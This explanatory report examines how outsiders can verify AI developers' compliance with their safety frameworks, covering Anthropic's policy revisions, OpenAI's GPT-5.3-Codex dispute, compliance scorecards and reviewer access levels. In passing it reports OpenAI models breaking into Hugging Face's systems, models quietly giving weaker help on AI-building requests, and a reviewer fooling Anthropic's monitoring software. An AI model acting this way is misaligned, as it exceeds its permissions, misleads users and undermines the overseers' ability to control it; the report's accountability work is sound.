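In February 2026 Anthropic set a threshold for AI systems that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic confirmed in April that it meant the rate of improvement.

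Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a combined ninefold gain. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain, so AI would have to raise the gain to about 81-fold in one year to double the rate of progress. Making researchers twice as productive might speed up progress much less, because doubling one input does not necessarily double the rate of progress. The company would therefore probably cross the threshold sooner if the threshold refers to researchers' productivity.

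Anthropic told the public that the April edits did not significantly change the policy's substance. Its change log calls them "mostly clarificatory" but adds that the new definition involved some substantive changes. In July it revised the threshold again to address cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. For example, progress might have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold gain without AI's help, while AI tools restore the ninefold gain. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain would take two years at the slower pace, but progress is no faster than it used to be. Under the April wording, one could argue that this crossed the threshold. The July wording excludes it by also requiring progress to be double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and it admits that the threshold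 "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A developer's own staff can disagree about what a rule requires as much as outsiders do. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite, describes two ways colleagues understood Anthropic's earlier ASL-3 security standard. Some believed it required protecting model weights even from sophisticated technical employees with authorised access, which he thought unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it required less, and he believed the company probably met that lower standard even without one of its main new controls, a limit on how fast data could leave its systems. In May 2025, the month it activated the standard, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around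 a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. That argument is reasonable, but the amendment meant that a reviewer could have reached a different verdict in June than in April.

OpenAI had a more public dispute in February 2026 over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" cybersecurity capability, though it lacked definitive evidence of this. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. It called its framework's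 wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

Whoever was right about the text, the Midas Project had a good point when it said that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. OpenAI published its interpretation together with the model that benefited from it. That interpretation also depends on a condition that outsiders would struggle to check, because OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. California has required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January 2026, so a disagreement over one phrase can now become a legal question.

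Developers could prevent some of these disputes by testing a draft rule on borderline cases and publishing the answers alongside the rule. One sentence stating whether a model with high cyber capability but little autonomy needs the extra safeguards would have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex in advance.

### Rules that are too easy to keep

A developer that expects others to judge its compliance with precise rules has a reason to write rules it cannot break. In *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, Schwab raises this objection to a New York law that treats a breach of a developer's own framework as a violation. Companies that promise little will find it easiest to comply. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly told Nolan that California's law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, change it as needed,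 and neither violate it nor lie about it.

The imaginary developer could exploit this by limiting its rule to models it opens to every employee. It might then have 12 eligible events a year, review all of them on time and report 100% compliance. Compliance with the earlier rule was lower, at 97.9%, but that rule covered 35 times as many events.

Anthropic says it could have taken a similar shortcut by defining its higher levels of safeguards so that compliance was easy, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead, it stopped promising to meet those levels unilaterally. This was more honest than keeping a rule that meant little, but either choice would have left a compliance reviewer with less to check.

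Rules can also be too strict. Karnofsky argues that when staff find a requirement unreasonable, they may work hard to satisfy its letter and neglect its purpose. He also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the abilities that would have triggered a pause, although he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and cites Anthropic's work on stopping users from bypassing its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as a partial success. Karnofsky helped design the policy he is defending, but his account of the pressure is still useful because it does not make his employer look good.

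The usual reply to the objection is to pair compliance reviews with adequacy reviews. Schwab proposes that assessors check compliance, repeat the developer's capability tests, attack its safeguards, and judge whether the framework can manage the risks it covers. Even if the developer complied perfectly with the 12-event rule, an adequacy reviewer would soon notice that employees were giving models internet access hundreds of times a year without any review.

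This works well for gaps in coverage, because a reviewer can list risky events and see which ones the rule misses. It works less well for disputes about how much protection is enough. Schwab calls adequacy the hardest part to put into practice because no authoritative standard exists. Schwab wants the law to require the assessment first and regulators to set minimum criteria later. Until regulators set those criteria, two competent reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same framework, and a developer that picks its own reviewer could choose the more lenient one.

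Anthropic's yearly third-party review covers procedure. Outside review of its risk reports is much closer to an adequacy review, because the reviewers must address the strength of Anthropic's reasoning and recommend ways to reduce the risk. But this second review is mandatory only if a heavily redacted report covers highly capable models or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. Anthropic could therefore pass its procedural review in a year when no outsider had to judge whether the procedures were good enough.

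Developers are also more tempted to weaken a rule when following it would do more harm to their business. Pausing development could make a company lose its place in the market, so executives have a strong reason to narrow a promise to pause. Recording who approved a model, and when, takes very little effort. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could require its board to approve the deployment of models above a certain capability, which they consider a relatively easy way to increase accountability. Developers have less to gain from weakening procedures like these, so they can make them precise even while they keep their promises about pausing vague.

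## Publishing versions and tracking changes

Anthropic has published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, so when it claims to have followed the policy, it could mean any of nine sets of rules. If staff finish a round of tests three months and three days after the last one, they are arguably late under version 1.0, which set a three-month interval, but nearly three months early under version 2.0, which allowed six months. An outsider has to judge the claim by the version in force on the date of the event, so the developer needs to say which version that was and keep it where people can find it.

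### What to publish with each change

Every version should carry a number and an effective date on the document itself, as Anthropic's do. The date on a web page is a poor substitute. Anthropic last updated its policy page on December 2, 2026, but the current version was still 3.4, from July, so a citation to "the December policy" would not match any version.

The developer should publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so that staff never work under a framework that outsiders have not seen. Anthropic promises to do this, and some laws now set their own deadlines.

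Old versions need to stay online because reviewers usually ask about events from months earlier. Anthropic keeps its old policies on its website but has promised only to maintain the current one. It does say it will keep past editions of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists its public safety goals.

Anthropic's roadmap archive, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, keeps each former goal in its original wording, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it reports doing. One goal was to get better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, in the filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's own method had to match all the outsiders who hunt for jailbreaks in its reward programme. The company declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing its automated system with the outsiders' results on its biological weapons filters.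 The original goal also covered the chemical weapons filters, so a reader can ask what Anthropic did about those.

A new version should also come with a redline, a copy that marks every change from the previous version. Summaries leave out changes even when the company isn't trying to hide them. In version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. Anthropic disclosed this in the policy's change log and explained that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. But the summary on its policy page mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In mid-2026 the page still had no redline for version 2.1, so someone who read only the page would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped the earlier commitment.

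The page also lacked redlines for 2.0 and 3.0, the two biggest revisions. A redline of a complete rewrite like 3.0 would mark almost every line, so a table matching each old commitment to its replacement would be more useful.

A redline shows what changed but not why, so the developer should also give its reasons. Anthropic does this well, often writing a paragraph for each change in its change log. The log is weaker on approval. It does not record when the board voted or whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust objected, so a reviewer would have to ask for the minutes.

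### Nine versions in three years

| Version | Effective date | Days in force | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | 392 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 167 | Made tests and safeguards more flexible; added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 44 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
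| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 286 | Excluded more insiders from a security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 37 | Withdrew the pause commitment; added risk reports and the roadmap |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 27 | Redefined the AI research threshold; stated that it may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 | Let the trust request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 43 | Revised a chemical and biological weapons threshold and the rules on off-cycle updates |
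| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Still in force in early December | Revised the AI research threshold again; changed who sees full risk reports; required disclosure of redactions |

Versions 3.0 to 3.3 of Anthropic's safety framework lasted about a month each, while the company publishes a risk report only every three to six months. An outsider checking its compliance for the year from February 2026 would need at least five texts and would have to sort events by date before judging any of them.

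Frequent revision is not a bad sign in itself. Anthropic wrote version 3.1 partly because readers had found ambiguous wording, and in 3.2 it gave the trust more power over the company. Its risk reports also make the changes fairly easy to follow. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic stated that it was implementing version 3 of the policy. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has a section near the start on changes to the policy since the previous report.

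### Finding the version in force

Suppose Anthropic released a model to the public on May 20, 2026. Version 3.2 of its framework would apply, because 3.3 took effect six days later. In 3.3, Anthropic changed its rules on off-cycle updates, the analyses of individual models that it publishes between risk reports. A reviewer checking whether Anthropic had to publish one for this release would therefore need the wording of 3.2. The redline for 3.3 is the quickest way to see what changed.

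Later events involving the same model can fall under later versions. If Anthropic discovered on June 1 that staff had departed from one of the model's safeguards that morning, the reviewer would consult version 3.3. A risk report on the model in August would have to meet version 3.4. The statement "We complied with version 3.2" could therefore be true of the release without covering the later events.

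Some duties may also arise before a rule changes and still be unfinished afterward. On May 26, Anthropic might still have been working on an analysis that it owed under the old rule, and the change log does not specify which wording would then apply. A developer could settle this in advance by adding a sentence to its framework, for example that any duty that has already arisen continues under the old version. Otherwise the company can choose whichever wording it has satisfied.

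### Changing a rule just before it applies

Judging a company by the version in force is less useful if the company rewrote that version days before the event. Version 2.2, which narrowed the wording of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, took effect on May 14, 2025. Anthropic first activated the standard later that month, at most 17 days after the change.

Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a very skilled employee working secretly for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote, but it let the company meet the standard without protecting its models from some of the people best placed to steal them.

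The timing could have an innocent explanation, since people read a standard more closely when they are about to apply it, and they find mistakes. Anthropic also argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the danger of misuse. For AI research abilities, it thought the danger lay mostly in sabotage by the AI itself, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing the model.

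But Anthropic cited no new evidence for those reasons, which would have been just as good on March 31, when it issued version 2.1 without listing any change to the footnote. The obvious difference in May was that the company would soon have to meet the standard, although this does not make its argument wrong.

Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated AI research on July 8, 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that by November 10 the company had determined that it met the threshold. METR, which had seen an unredacted version of the relevant analysis, thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed it by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view. An assessment dated July 7 would have used the April definition, which was easier to meet. Without the company's private estimates, readers cannot tell whether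 Anthropic would have met that definition sooner.

A waiting period would make such changes less suspicious. A developer could delay any amendment that weakens a safeguard until 60 days after publication, unless the board declares an emergency and explains it. Under that rule, the insider amendment would have taken effect on July 13, 2025. In May, Anthropic would have had to meet the stricter wording, delay the model, or report a deviation, and outsiders would have learned something from any of these.

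### Withdrawing the commitment to pause

In version 2.2 of its safety policy, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In version 3.0, it turned its most demanding standards into recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic argued against pausing alone on the grounds that safety is a collective action problem, in which the result depends on what everyone does. The old policy limited the risk from Anthropic's own models, but what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. A careful company that stopped could also lose its ability to do leading safety research. Anthropic also doubted that it could keep the old promise. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently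 not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, a lone developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". Withdrawing the promise early was more honest than abandoning it on the day it applied. But Anthropic gave up the commitment because of a prediction, and nobody will find out whether a pause would have been as futile as the company expected.

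The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the rewrite as part of a trend in which AI companies weaken their commitments as the profits at stake grow. It added that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked a robust commitment against releasing AI that they themselves judged highly dangerous. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* includes a more mixed reaction from Chris Painter, METR's director. He liked the emphasis on public risk reports and goals that outsiders could verify, but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm.

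Other critics called the rewrite a broken promise and said people had relied on the old commitment when they chose where to work. Anthropic's defenders point out that the company had always kept the right to revise the policy. Both can be correct. Anthropic could withdraw the commitment without breaching any version in force, so a compliance review would find no deviation, but people who had trusted the earlier wording still lost an assurance they thought they had.

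Anthropic retained some commitments to delay, which appear in an appendix to version 3.4. If it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk. It also promises to match its competitors' safety if there is strong evidence that all those with comparable models have contained their risks. But the company expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, which would make a breach very hard to prove.

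Anthropic has still held back a model since dropping the commitment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that in November the company postponed a release to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and might wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers need to slow down. The delay is decent evidence of what Anthropic is willing to do, but weak evidence of what it will do next time, because the delay was voluntary and Anthropic could have cut it to a week without breaking a promise in its policy.

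### How other developers record changes

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, records its changes in a single framework. OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents, so comparing versions of one will not show when another has changed its effect. For example, OpenAI explained how it interprets its framework in the safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, and comparing versions of the framework would not have revealed this.

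An early 2025 copy of METR's index has a "last updated" field for only two of the twelve published policies, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's. Many of the others were new, so the missing field was not necessarily a sign of neglect. OpenAI had labelled its framework "Beta" and xAI had labelled its "Draft". Such labels leave readers unsure whether the company considers itself bound by the text, so a developer that uses one should state whether it does.

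### What outside trackers catch

Some trackers compare a company's documents with what it promised to publish. In February 2025, when the commitments from the Seoul summit fell due, The Midas Project (2025) published a tracker covering the sixteen companies that had signed them. It found that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. This method is good at catching missing documents and sections, which companies are unlikely to announce. The Midas Project also monitors leading AI companies' practices, and its website has a section called Watchtower.

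Archives are useful when a company removes an old document, but they can fall behind. In June 2026, the entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, still described the October 2024 version, although Anthropic had issued six versions since. A reader who trusted the entry would have thought the company was still bound by safety levels that it had stopped using as requirements in February.

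Automated tools are faster, but someone has to decide which documents they monitor and which changes count. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic · Governance* reports three significant policy changes in the eight months from March 2026. Anthropic issued four new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy in that period, so the count cannot include them all. ConductAtlas rates changes by their effect on consumers, and the documents it lists include the privacy policy and the acceptable use policy. Its *OpenAI · Governance* reports six changes, a count that likewise draws on consumer terms and privacy documents. Neither count measures how often the company changed its safety rules.

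In a 2026 newsletter, Zinner compared three successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it deleted a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the automated research threshold, and disclosed that it had met the threshold on the basis of what it expected from future models.

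Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was from August. Anyone tracking only the policy would have missed the news, because Anthropic had changed its view of whether it had crossed the threshold but had not changed the threshold's wording.

### Changes that leave the framework alone

A company can also change its internal procedures without revising its framework. In February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff a new policy on reporting breaches but did not post it publicly until March 24. For at least three weeks, employees had reporting channels that outsiders could not read about. The delay did no obvious harm because the new policy gave staff more options, but the public would have had to wait just as long to find out if Anthropic had removed a channel.

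Other changes appear in documents that few people think of as rules. In *11th June 2026*, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) describes an outcry after people read in one of Anthropic's system cards that its new models would detect requests related to building advanced language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, so that users would see when an older model took over. It listed neither the safeguard nor the correction among the changes in version 3.4, the next edition of its policy.

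If a developer doesn't publish its internal procedures, it can make its oversight much weaker without changing its public promise or outsiders noticing. For example, it could promise that "staff review every serious alert", then tell its reviewers to spend two minutes on each alert instead of twenty. To show when procedures change, the developer could publish a list of them, with the version number and effective date of each, while keeping the instructions confidential. A cryptographic timestamp could later prove that a given text existed by its effective date. If the list showed that version 7 of the alert procedure had replaced version 6 on October 3, an auditor would know to ask for both.

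## Checking a developer from the public record

Anyone with a copy of a developer's framework can use public records to check whether the company kept some of its commitments. The checker lists each commitment separately, works out what public evidence the company would leave by keeping it, and looks for that evidence and its date. The checker then marks each commitment as met, breached or impossible to determine, using the version of the framework in force at the time.

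Working out the trace takes the most care, because a company can keep some promises without publishing anything.

| Commitment | Public trace | What a missing trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months | A dated report | A breach, once six months have passed since the last one |
| Anthropic discloses every redaction in those reports | A note at each cut | Very little, since a report with hidden cuts looks like a report with none |
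| OpenAI reviews a model's safety before staff start using it | None that OpenAI has to publish | Very little, since the review may have taken place in private |

A company's statement that it followed its framework does not count as a trace, because it only repeats the claim. Checkers should also save copies of what they find, because *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies often withdraw old documents or bury them deep in their websites. It helps to have two people assess each commitment separately. When two members of Wang's team did this for 480 judgements, they agreed on only 75.6%, partly because the commitments were vague.

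### One commitment worked through

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, is a good test of the method because the relevant documents are public and the two sides still disagree. The OpenAI Preparedness Framework of April 15, 2025, the version then in force, lists the safeguards required for a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, which roughly means that the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking. For "large-scale internal deployment", the safeguards include protection against misalignment, in which the model itself works against its developer.

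The checker first has to establish whether the rule applied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three sets of hacking tests, so OpenAI treated it as High. OpenAI's staff were also using the model, but the company does not say how many, so an outsider can only presume that the internal use was large-scale.

An outsider would expect the public record to include an account of the safeguards showing that they met the High standard. OpenAI instead describes software that monitored its employees' use of Codex asynchronously, so it could find bad behaviour but not block it. The company acknowledges that this would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment, but it thought the monitoring gave some evidence that the model was unlikely to misbehave.

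This looks like a breach unless the rule applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, as OpenAI maintains. The framework offers some support for each side. Its entry on High cybersecurity capability includes the phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but in the description of the risk rather than the list of safeguards. In a separate table on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it may respond to that ability by requiring a misalignment report for any model rated High. This slightly supports OpenAI's reading, since the extra rule would hardly be needed for models rated High in cybersecurity if that rating already triggered the safeguards.

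It also helps to know how people interpreted a rule before anyone had a stake in what it meant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a newsletter analysis from April 2025, said that under the framework, High cybersecurity capability would "probably" require misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

On the critics' reading, OpenAI breached the commitment if its internal use was large-scale, but on OpenAI's reading nobody can determine whether the rule applied, because the company had no robust test of long-range autonomy. A reviewer should therefore record compliance as impossible to determine, and note that the wording favours the critics' reading and that neither reading supports marking the commitment as met.

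No authority has publicly settled the question. Nolan reported in February that California's attorney general, who can enforce the state's AI safety law, would not confirm or deny an investigation. The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, who said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. If Johnston is right about their autonomy, OpenAI's February defence would not apply to the newer models, but this does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

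Several experts also told Nolan that the July models might have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston thought a plain reading of the threshold supported this, but he noted that one version requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the public did not know how severe the July exploits were. OpenAI did not answer questions about the threshold but promised a technical report after its review. In August it paused its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, according to eWeek. Anyone checking whether OpenAI kept its promise would still have to decide whether pausing one run counts as halting development.

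### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was simpler, because both sides agreed on the dates. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on the abilities and safety of its new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document that summarises a model's tests and limitations. Google told critics that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model was generally available. It published a short card on April 16 and a more detailed one by the end of the month.

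In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments from the Seoul summit. Google said it had kept them. The commitments were voluntary, so no regulator had to rule on the dispute.

The public record shows that people could use the model for about three weeks before Google published any card. Whether this was a breach depends on whether an experimental version counts as a release. Google's distinction would make sense for a trial with a few invited testers, but it is much less convincing when anyone can use the model, because the label doesn't change the possible harms. A developer could avoid this argument by promising to publish the card on the first day that anyone outside the company and its invited testers gets access.

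### What the scorecards measure

Researchers have also scored many companies at once, on either what the companies have written or what they have done. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation SaferAI graded only the wording of twelve frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, with "we may consider" earning less than "we will". Two researchers split the initial scoring, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

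The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scores are low partly because the team chose a demanding standard. But a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without devising new provisions.

The gap was widest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company that copied the best provisions there would score 75%, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored nothing for internal audit, and only Anthropic described in detail a role like chief risk officer. These commitments matter a great deal for human oversight and don't depend on new science, so the low scores are harder to excuse than low scores for predicting unknown dangers.

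SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for each score, so readers can check whether G42's was generous. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the company's 2026 rewrite.

Stelling and colleagues graded each framework as if the company would follow it, so a company could break every promise in its framework without lowering its score. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results.

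Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct. They examined sixteen companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, starting in 2023. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They left out leaks and press reports. The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple.

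A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that they found a breach. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero, though some of them may have had good security that they preferred not to describe. The low average for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, 34%, is more worrying. A company that pays people to find flaws has good reason to advertise it, so if there is no sign of such a programme, it probably doesn't exist.

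Some of the high scores also mean less than they seem to. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but half of them got the points even though they made no models that generate audio or images. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

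The newest broad scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), combines evidence of what companies say and do with reviewers' opinions. The institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven reviewers graded each company in six areas containing 37 indicators, and each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the grades but kept individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. One reviewer founded Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex.

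| | Stelling and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the score covers | Wording of the framework | Public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Reviewers' overall judgement of safety practices |
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |

The two studies measured different things about different promises, so Anthropic's results of 34% and 80% do not mean that its conduct is better than its written commitments. The companies' ranking can also change with the kind of evidence. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind on wording because it made more explicit commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind did better in the index, which also covers areas such as testing and information sharing.

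Even the index's separate grade for safety frameworks reflects more than published documents. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published frameworks, yet both received a D-, which the Future of Life Institute attributes largely to Chinese regulation. Anthropic received the highest framework grade, a B-, and also led on governance and accountability, with a B.

The index is most useful for checking oversight where the reviewers identify a specific gap. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without executives' agreement. They also wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling the Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can follow up on these findings, for example by checking whether the next version of Google DeepMind's framework names such a body. A change in grade from C to C+ is less useful because it could just mean that one reviewer graded more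 generously.

### When a missing document proves nothing

A missing document can prove little when companies decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them, as a New York City law on hiring software shows. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to commission an independent audit for racial and gender bias every year, post the results online, and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

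For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers much as a job-seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city had posted an audit.

The researchers could not conclude that employers without a posted audit had broken the law, because those employers might be exempt or might not use such software. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could buy the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how much weight its recruiters gave the scores. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

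The audits that employers did post may also give too favourable a picture. They reported 386 impact ratios, each comparing a tool's selection rate for one group with its rate for the group it selected most often. Only nine were below 0.8, a common warning level for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market scored below 0.8, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Someone who relies on what companies choose to disclose may also see mostly good results.

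A later government audit suggests that some of the uncertainty came from poor checking. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city's consumer protection department had found one problem among 32 companies. The comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance in the same group (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", and the department agreed to most of the recommendations (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). More careful checking clearly helped, but some uncertainty remained because the comptroller's team identified only potential breaches.

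The same uncertainty arises when Anthropic decides which deviations are noteworthy, or OpenAI decides which internal deployments are large-scale, and then publishes nothing.

A developer could fix much of this by promising to publish a short statement, with the date and the reason, whenever it decides a rule does not apply. For example, it might write that staff had recorded nine deviations since February and it considered none of them noteworthy. An employee or an auditor could then contradict the statement. OpenAI did something similar when it explained in its system card why GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the extra safeguards. Critics rejected the explanation, but they would have had much less to dispute if OpenAI had not published it.

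## Reviews by outsiders who see confidential material

Some outsiders can read a company's confidential material and tell the public whether the company's published account is fair. How much they can establish depends on what the company lets them see. For example, METR had very different levels of access when it reviewed two parts of Anthropic's risk report of August 14, 2026.

### Four levels of access

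| Level | What the reviewer sees | Claims about oversight that become checkable |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | The published text, with redactions | Whether the report came out on time and covers the required subjects; which deviations the company admits |
| Private report | The text with few or no redactions | Whether the public version omits something important or sounds more certain than the private one |
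| Interviews and data | Staff, and records that the company hands over | When employees got a model, who approved it, and whether colleagues give the same account |
| Employee-like access | Internal tools and systems, without a request for each item | Whether the company's account matches records it did not select; whether a safeguard works when someone tests it |

Readers can learn of some problems from the public text alone. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to a lapse that Anthropic had disclosed in the August report. For eleven months, until April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons did not run on those chats. Readers can also check whether Anthropic publishes each report on time, which means within 30 days of the date through which it covers the company's models. The August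 report covered models as of July 15 and came out exactly 30 days later. But readers cannot find out who was responsible for the filters, or how long staff knew about the problem before they fixed it.

A reviewer who has the private report can compare it with the public version. When METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude, Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the case of the contractor chats, such a reviewer could learn whether the public version left anything out, but would still have only Anthropic's account of what happened.

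A reviewer with access to interviews and data can ask who did what and when. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one member of staff and ten business days in which to test the model. This gave METR a lot of data about the model but very little about the people overseeing it, since METR could not compare the interviewee's account with a colleague's. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR, in a longer project that autumn, learned the date on which an unreleased model became available to most Anthropic employees. A reviewer can use such a date to check whether a required approval came first.

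A reviewer with employee-like access can find problems that the company does not know about. METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks working inside Anthropic and disabled or fooled some of its monitoring software with modest effort. Reading a risk report would not have revealed this. A reviewer with the same access could look for other traffic that the biological weapons filters had missed, instead of waiting for Anthropic to disclose it.

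### When Anthropic must accept a review

Under section 3.6 of its policy, Anthropic must accept outside review of a risk report if the report is heavily redacted and covers "highly capable" models, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests the review. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. That threshold is met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress.

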